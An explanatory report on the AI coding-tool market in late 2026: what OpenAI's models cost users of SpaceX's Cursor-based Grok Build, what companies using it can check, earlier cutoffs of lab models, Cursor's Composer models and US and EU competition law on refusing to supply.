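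All three options remain available after the agreement. Codex is the best fallback for people who need OpenAI's newest models, and another lab's model is the best fallback for work that depends on cloud agents.

### What a month of OpenAI's models costs

Take a developer on the $30 Premium plan. Over a month, her agent sends a model 10 million tokens of new text and 60 million tokens of cached text, and gets 2 million tokens back. Cached text is material the model has processed recently, such as project files that the harness sends again at each step, and it costs much less. The token counts are illustrative, but the prices are from OpenAI's rate card, which lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output:

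10 × $2.00 + 60 × $0.20 + 2 × $10.00 = $52

With the subscription, she pays $82. GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much in every category, so the same work would cost $260, or $290 with the subscription. The rate card is probably a good guide to Grok Build's prices for GPT-6, because SpaceX charges list price for third-party models and the card matches Cursor's November price for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures leave out tax and any charge for putting text into the cache.

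Using her own key would not save her money, since she would pay OpenAI the same $52 and SpaceX the same $30. On a $30 Teams seat, the extra fee would apply to all 72 million tokens:

72 × $0.25 = $18

That brings the total for GPT-6 Sol to $100, with or without her own key.

Grok 4.7 would cost $62 at list price for the same tokens, more than GPT-6 Sol, because its cached input costs more:

10 × $2.00 + 60 × $0.50 + 2 × $6.00 = $62

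Premium includes a weekly pool of usage for SpaceX's own models, so a subscriber pays extra for Grok only after using up the pool but pays for GPT-6 from the first request. The agreement made OpenAI's models available again, but at a disadvantage they did not have on the older plans, which included a separate pool for third-party models.

GPT-6.2 may cost users less. OpenAI promises lower costs and better results from fewer output tokens in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. EconoTimes found no prices for either model in Grok Build's December update. If GPT-6.2 Sol charged the same rates but used a quarter fewer output tokens, a user who now spends $20 a month on output tokens would save $5.

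### What a company should check now

Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) pointed out that the models in a company's editor depend on contracts the company is not part of. The first thing for a company to check is whether its developers are on an older plan or The X Subscription, because that determines whether the subscription includes any third-party usage.

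The menu does not always show which model is handling a request. On Teams and Enterprise plans, the Cursor Router feature can send a request to a third-party model. According to Cursor's *Usage and limits*, helper agents can also use one while the menu still shows Auto, Grok or Composer. Both count as third-party usage. A company that has not approved OpenAI as a supplier should therefore check these settings as well as the menu, and set a monthly spending limit.

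**Training and privacy.** Before the acquisition, Cursor told customers that its Privacy Mode kept their code out of model training. Administrators of a Teams plan can enforce the setting for everyone. Because the editor's owner now trains Grok, companies have reason to check that the current terms still include this protection and that it covers prompts, code and records of which edits developers kept. The protections in the December agreement limit what SpaceX may do with OpenAI's models and outputs, but they don't cover customers' own code.

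Privacy Mode also works differently for some models and features. Anthropic stores what agents send to and receive from Claude Fable 5.1 to look for harmful use, but does not train on this data. Customers with Privacy Mode on must approve this storage before using the model. OpenAI also monitors Astra for dangerous use, so it would be sensible to check whether it has a similar condition in Grok Build. Origin, Cursor's service for storing code, uses the Privacy Mode setting of whoever owns the repository (the project's stored files and history). If a contractor owns the repository containing a company's code, the contractor's setting applies.

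A company can measure how much it depends on OpenAI's models before it has to leave them. It could run 30 recent jobs that have reliable tests on both its usual model and a second one, then compare how many pass, what they cost and how long people spend correcting them. If 24 jobs pass on the first model and 22 on the second, the difference could easily be chance. If only 12 pass on the second, the company would need to rewrite its instructions or accept worse results.

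Instructions are easier to move if the team keeps them in ordinary project files and removes rules that only correct one model's habits. Changing editors is harder. Tech Dev Notes reported in September that Cursor requires its own variable names in one settings file, so even plugins that follow a shared standard may need editing. Cloud agents and automations would take more work because the team would have to rebuild them on another company's service.

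### The legal position in Europe

European law would have given developers little help if OpenAI had gone through with the cutoff. The switching rules in the EU's Data Act help customers who choose to leave a cloud provider, but not those whose provider withdraws. Customers can switch on two months' notice and move their data and other assets within 30 days, and from January 2027 the provider may not charge for the switch, The Next Web reported.

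A Berlin company that used OpenAI's models through Cursor was not OpenAI's customer, and it is unsettled whether the Act covers access to a model at all. The Act defines cloud services broadly enough to cover many services that companies rent over the internet, and a model running on OpenAI's computers looks like one of them. But the definition refers to computing resources that the customer can configure, and someone who sends a prompt and receives an answer controls very little of the computing.

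Even a ruling that the Act covers models would be of limited use to a company that loses access to one. The company could take its prompts, records and perhaps its own training examples, but it would have no right to take the model. The rules might be more useful if the company then left Grok Build and wanted to retrieve code or records from SpaceX's cloud services. To protect itself against losing a model, the company would need terms in its contract with SpaceX, such as a minimum notice period before a model is removed and the right to cancel early with a refund.

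## What does the episode show about competition among AI coding tools?

The episode shows that a lab can use access to its models as leverage over a competitor that makes a coding tool. It is weaker evidence that labs will keep their best models for themselves, because OpenAI eventually supplied SpaceX with Astra as well as its older models. Most makers of AI coding tools still buy models from companies that compete with them. They get some protection from having their own models but very little from competition law.

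### The main tools in late 2026

Most of the large AI coding tools now belong to companies that also make leading models. Cognition, which makes the Devin agent and bought the Windsurf editor in 2025, is among the largest coding-tool companies that remain independent.

| Tool | Owner | Models offered | Usage or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Claude | About $15.1 billion annualised revenue in August (estimate) |
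| Codex | OpenAI | GPT | About 20 million weekly users in August, apparently including ChatGPT Work |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | 4.7 million paying subscribers in January |
| Antigravity, Jules | Google | Mainly Gemini; Antigravity launched with Claude too | No comparable figure |
| Grok Build | SpaceX | Grok, Composer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and open-weight models | $608 million revenue from 14 August to 30 September |
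| Devin, Windsurf | Cognition | Its own and several labs' | $82 million annualised revenue for Windsurf alone in July 2025 |

Claude Code probably earns the most of the AI coding tools. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) cites estimates by the data firm TickerTrends that put Claude Code's annualised revenue above $14 billion in June, up from about $2.5 billion in February. Growth then nearly stopped for several weeks. In the four weeks to 10 August, Claude Code grew by 5.2 percent and Codex by 20.8 percent. Even so, the August estimate for Claude Code is more than three times the annual revenue implied by Cursor's first weeks under SpaceX.

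The Codex figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in June, about 20 percent of them knowledge workers, who mostly make reports, spreadsheets and the like. That leaves roughly 4 million others, mainly developers. In July OpenAI began to count users of Codex and ChatGPT Work together, without explaining what made a user "active", as 凤凰网 complained in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026). The 20 million users reported in August therefore can't be read as a fivefold rise in programmers.

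On its October earnings call, Microsoft said that use of paid credits for GitHub's agent features had more than doubled, but the part of the call covered in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) includes no new user count for GitHub Copilot. Google's best-known figure, over 1 billion monthly users, is for the Gemini app and doesn't measure how many people write code with Antigravity.

Grok Build is smaller than Claude Code but strong among businesses. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) counted more than 1 million daily users in the spring, and Sacra's *Cursor* attributes about 60 percent of revenue to large corporate buyers. SpaceX also has the money to be patient. Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) reports that the company's AI revenue overtook that of Starlink, its satellite internet business, in the third quarter, though part of the AI revenue comes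 from computing leases.

### One lab's models or many

Claude Code and Codex are each built around one lab's models, while Grok Build and GitHub Copilot offer models from several labs, including competitors of their owners.

A lab that makes both the model and the harness can fit them to each other. For example, OpenAI has trained its coding models to edit files using a particular patch format, whereas Anthropic's models usually quote the old text and supply a replacement. Codex only has to handle OpenAI's format well, but Grok Build has to support both, and its engineers have to retest their instructions whenever a lab releases a new model. IDC thinks developing the model and harness together can bring improvements that are harder to achieve when separate companies make them.

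A tool with many models is useful because no lab stays ahead for long. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which is better at a task. Grok Build users can switch between the two labs' models from a menu, without changing tools as a Claude Code user would have to.

Software can also choose the model. Microsoft's general-purpose Copilot assistant has an "auto" mode that sends each task to whichever model promises the best mix of quality, speed and cost. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*, reports that 90 percent of queries used it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that such routing makes models compete for every prompt. Millward also reports that Nadella had told investors in July that models are "an input", and had predicted that customers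 would favour vendors who can prove that they aren't exploiting customers' knowledge for themselves. Microsoft sells this kind of product, so Nadella stands to gain from the argument, but it describes the doubt about Grok Build quite well.

The labs have a clear advantage on price. Suppose a developer pays $20 a month and uses tokens that have a list price of $50 and cost the lab $20 to produce. A lab that sells her its own tool breaks even, while a code-editor company that buys the tokens at list price loses $30.

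Cursor had this problem on a large scale. Sacra estimated its gross margin at about minus 20 percent, so it spent about $120 serving customers for every $100 they paid. Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack* estimates Cursor's annualised revenue at $4 billion in May. At that margin, the shortfall would be about $800 million a year, before the cost of developing the product. Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, including the cost of training its models. The two measures cover different costs, and Cursor's is an outside estimate, but the gap is very wide.

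Labs can use this advantage to give away usage. In July, OpenAI lifted a five-hour usage limit on several paid plans and repeatedly reset customers' allowances. Within hours of OpenAI announcing 7 million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price for Claude Fable 5 and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by half, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. An editor paying by the token can't easily match these offers. It also can't just run on customers' Claude subscriptions, because Anthropic began blocking outside harnesses that did so in January 2026.

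Companies that make code editors have responded by passing the cost on to users. GitHub moved to usage-based billing, and SpaceX's newer plans charge list price for third-party models. SpaceX can also undercut the labs with Grok, and Semafor saw Claude Code's rising prices as an opening for SpaceX.

Security of supply is less one-sided. Claude Code will not lose Claude because of a contract dispute, but its users can't switch to another company's models within the tool if Anthropic runs short of computing power or falls behind. OpenAI's own users had some of these problems in July, when traffic reached about twice its previous peak and OpenAI cut the text a Codex session could hold from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens, though OpenAI blamed the cut on unexpected billing problems.

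A tool with several suppliers is more likely to lose one than a tool with a single supplier, but much less likely to lose all of them. If each of three labs had a 10 percent chance of withdrawing in a given year, and their decisions were independent, the chance of losing at least one would be 27 percent and the chance of losing all three would be 0.1 percent. But the decisions aren't independent. When a competitor buys the tool, every lab has a reason to leave at the same time, which is why Anthropic's decision in August to stay with Cursor mattered so much.

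### IDC's argument and the reversal

Six days after the notice, IDC argued that OpenAI had turned access to its models into "a competitive instrument". It expected the withdrawal to push the whole market towards tighter links between models and harnesses, and to give SpaceX more reason to improve Grok and combine it with Cursor's harness. IDC also thought developers underestimated Grok 4.6, which it said had gained "meaningful adoption" in Cursor, though it gave no figures.

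The December agreement undercuts IDC's view that OpenAI would give up revenue from Cursor to strengthen Codex. Either OpenAI valued exclusivity less than IDC thought, or SpaceX offered enough to outweigh it.

OpenAI also had evidence that Codex could grow without exclusivity. Codex had fewer than 1 million weekly users in February, and most of its growth came before the notice, while Cursor was selling OpenAI's models on normal terms. Claude Code's annualised revenue rose more than fivefold between February and June, while Anthropic was also supplying Cursor. Both labs were gaining developers so quickly that withholding models from a competitor's tool may have added little.

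The evidence better supports what IDC said about SpaceX. SpaceX gave the editor Grok's name, included Grok usage in subscriptions that charge extra for OpenAI's models, and kept releasing new versions of Grok. It probably would have done most of this anyway, since it bought Cursor to catch up with its rivals. But the agreement hasn't reversed any of it, so Grok and the editor are becoming more closely linked even as the editor offers more models.

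A supplier can still use access to its models as leverage, at least by threatening to withdraw it. OpenAI gained stronger protections without ever cutting Cursor off. Such a threat helps the supplier most when the customer believes it and the supplier never has to carry it out.

Customers can also threaten the labs that supply them. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Coding tools with a router can do the same less visibly by sending a lab fewer prompts.

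The balance of power may be shifting towards the labs as they find more customers. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but only 21 percent in the third quarter. Its annualised revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and a lab that size can lose one editor's business without much damage.

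### Earlier cutoffs

In early June 2025, Varun Mohan, then chief executive of Windsurf, wrote on X that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of the editor's direct capacity for its Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for roughly $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said at a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners. Windsurf users could still access Claude with their own API keys.

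OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire Mohan and some of his colleagues, and Cognition bought the rest of the company days later. With OpenAI no longer buying the company, Windsurf regained access to Claude.

WIRED reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools ahead of GPT-5's launch, and that this broke its terms against using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so the cutoff did not visibly slow it down.

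The reports that xAI's engineers lost access to Claude in Cursor in January 2026 rest mainly on a leaked staff memo by Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder. Wu wrote that Claude models had stopped responding in Cursor and that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against its major competitors. He expected xAI's productivity to suffer but thought the loss would push the company to build its own coding products. WIRED later reported the cutoff as fact, so it is fairly safe to accept that it happened. Anthropic's reasons are less certain because the memo gives them secondhand, from Cursor. xAI released its first coding agent four months after the cutoff, though it may already have been planning one.

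Cursor got far more warning than any of these. It had 76 days' notice and then an extension, while Windsurf had less than a week. The contract's notice terms must explain part of the difference. A company that negotiates a long exit period before anyone wants to buy it gets time to look for a deal.

The cutoffs of August 2025 and January 2026 affected a competing lab's own staff, who had other models to work with. Windsurf and Cursor, by contrast, were selling access to customers, so cutting them off would mostly hurt people who had nothing to do with the dispute. This may be one reason OpenAI moved slowly.

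Windsurf eventually got full access once it no longer seemed likely to belong to OpenAI. Cursor eventually got it too, although it still belonged to SpaceX in December and only the terms had changed. Cursor is therefore the more useful precedent for an editor whose new owner competes with its model suppliers, because it shows that such an editor can keep the suppliers' models without being sold again.

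Anthropic's behaviour changed even more. In January, it reportedly would not let xAI's engineers use Claude in Cursor, which another company then owned. By August, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, owned the editor, and Anthropic was promising more capacity for it. In between, Anthropic had begun to buy computing power from SpaceX. That purchase explains both decisions better than any stated policy on competitors does.

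### Composer and open-weight models

An editor can reduce its dependence on the labs by training its own model. Cursor released its first Composer model in October 2025 and has improved it several times. With Composer, Cursor controls the price, and no supplier can switch the model off.

However, Composer is only partly Cursor's own work. According to Sacra, Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. In March 2026, developers discovered that its predecessor, Composer 2, also started from Kimi. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, then said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2, and Cursor's own training accounted for the rest.

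This is a sensible way for the maker of a code editor to build a model. Training a large model from scratch is expensive and mostly teaches it general knowledge that an open-weight model already has. Cursor could start from Kimi and spend its money on reinforcement learning with realistic coding tasks, and its users give it an unusually good supply of those.

Downloading Moonshot's model also protects Cursor from a cutoff in a way that a contract can't, because Moonshot cannot take the files back or stop them from running. American hosting companies such as Fireworks offer the newer Kimi K3 on computers in the United States and don't keep customers' data, so using the model doesn't require sending code to China.

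But Moonshot could keep future versions of Kimi private or change their licence, and a company that had built its training around Kimi would then have to start again from another model. Users may also still want the best closed models for their hardest work, and Cursor tried to keep OpenAI's models even though it had had Composer since well before August 2026.

Politics is a further risk. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples ("US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen", The Record, November 2026). The chairs accept that the models are cheap, easy to adapt and good, but consider them a security risk that would take years to remove later. They want to bar the models from federal contract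 work and sensitive infrastructure.

Congress may not act on these recommendations. But SpaceX launches satellites and astronauts for the US government, so a ban would matter more to it than to most owners of a code editor. SpaceX might have to keep Composer out of its government work or rebuild it on an American model. The wording of the ban would determine whether it covered a model that has had as much further training as Composer.

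Unlike Cursor when it was independent, SpaceX could build the next Composer on Grok, or drop Composer and improve Grok, which it has trained with Cursor's help since version 4.5. Either way, it would no longer depend on Moonshot or OpenAI. But the editor's claim to be neutral would be weaker, because SpaceX would have even more reason to steer users to its own model.

An independent company such as Cognition has fewer choices. It can train on top of open-weight models, as Cursor did, but it has no affiliated frontier lab. That may also be its best protection, because OpenAI and Anthropic have less to fear from selling models to a company that doesn't own a direct rival to them, at least until someone buys it.

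### When a refusal to supply breaks competition law

American law generally lets a company choose its customers. The main exception is Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding competitors. To win a case under Section 2, SpaceX would first have had to show that OpenAI had monopoly power in some market or was dangerously close to having it.

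It would then have needed to fit its complaint into a narrow set of cases. The best known is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then ended the arrangement and refused to sell tickets to its rival even at the full public price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up a profitable arrangement to hurt a smaller competitor, without a good business reason. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court described that ruling as at or near the outer limit of the law.

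OpenAI's notice resembles the Aspen case in that OpenAI was ending a long and profitable relationship and was prepared to lose a lot of revenue. But OpenAI had a business reason, the risk of distillation, which Musk's testimony made hard to dismiss. Developers could also have kept buying access to OpenAI's models with their own API keys.

The claim would probably have failed earlier, on the question of monopoly power. Claude Code earned more than any estimate for Cursor, and Anthropic and Google both sold models that could replace OpenAI's for most coding. Matching prices also suggest close competition. GPT-6 Sol has the same input and output prices as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and GPT-6 Astra has the same prices as Claude Fable 5.1. Matching prices can also mean that sellers are avoiding a price war, but Anthropic estimates that its price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million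 between the second and third quarters.

Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. Under the *Bronner* judgment (1998), a refusal to supply is an abuse only if the product is indispensable to the customer, the refusal would probably eliminate all competition from that customer, and the supplier has no objective justification. Cursor could hardly have met this test, since Truell was telling customers that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of its traffic.

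A more recent ruling might have helped SpaceX a little. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that a dominant company's refusal to give access to a product can be illegal even if the product isn't indispensable, provided the company developed it for other companies to build on. OpenAI's API fits that description well, and Truell's phrase "neutral infrastructure" is consistent with it. But SpaceX would still have had to prove that OpenAI was dominant, and the ruling allows refusals for good reasons, such as security.

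The law is much stricter when competitors agree to refuse supply than when one company refuses alone. If OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to stop supplying Cursor, they could have broken American and European law even if neither was dominant. Anthropic instead offered more capacity.

The December agreement is also a contract between competitors, so the same rules apply to it. A ban on training Grok on answers from OpenAI's models would probably be acceptable as a way to protect OpenAI's work. A promise by SpaceX not to develop coding models, or to charge a minimum price for Grok, would be very hard to defend. Neither company has announced any such promise.

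European authorities have acted on access to AI products when the company controlling access had an obviously strong position. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's rules keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend them. Press coverage of OpenAI's notice and of the December agreement mentions no such step by an American or European authority. There could be a complaint that isn't public, but SpaceX has had little reason to pursue one since it got OpenAI's models back in its model menu.
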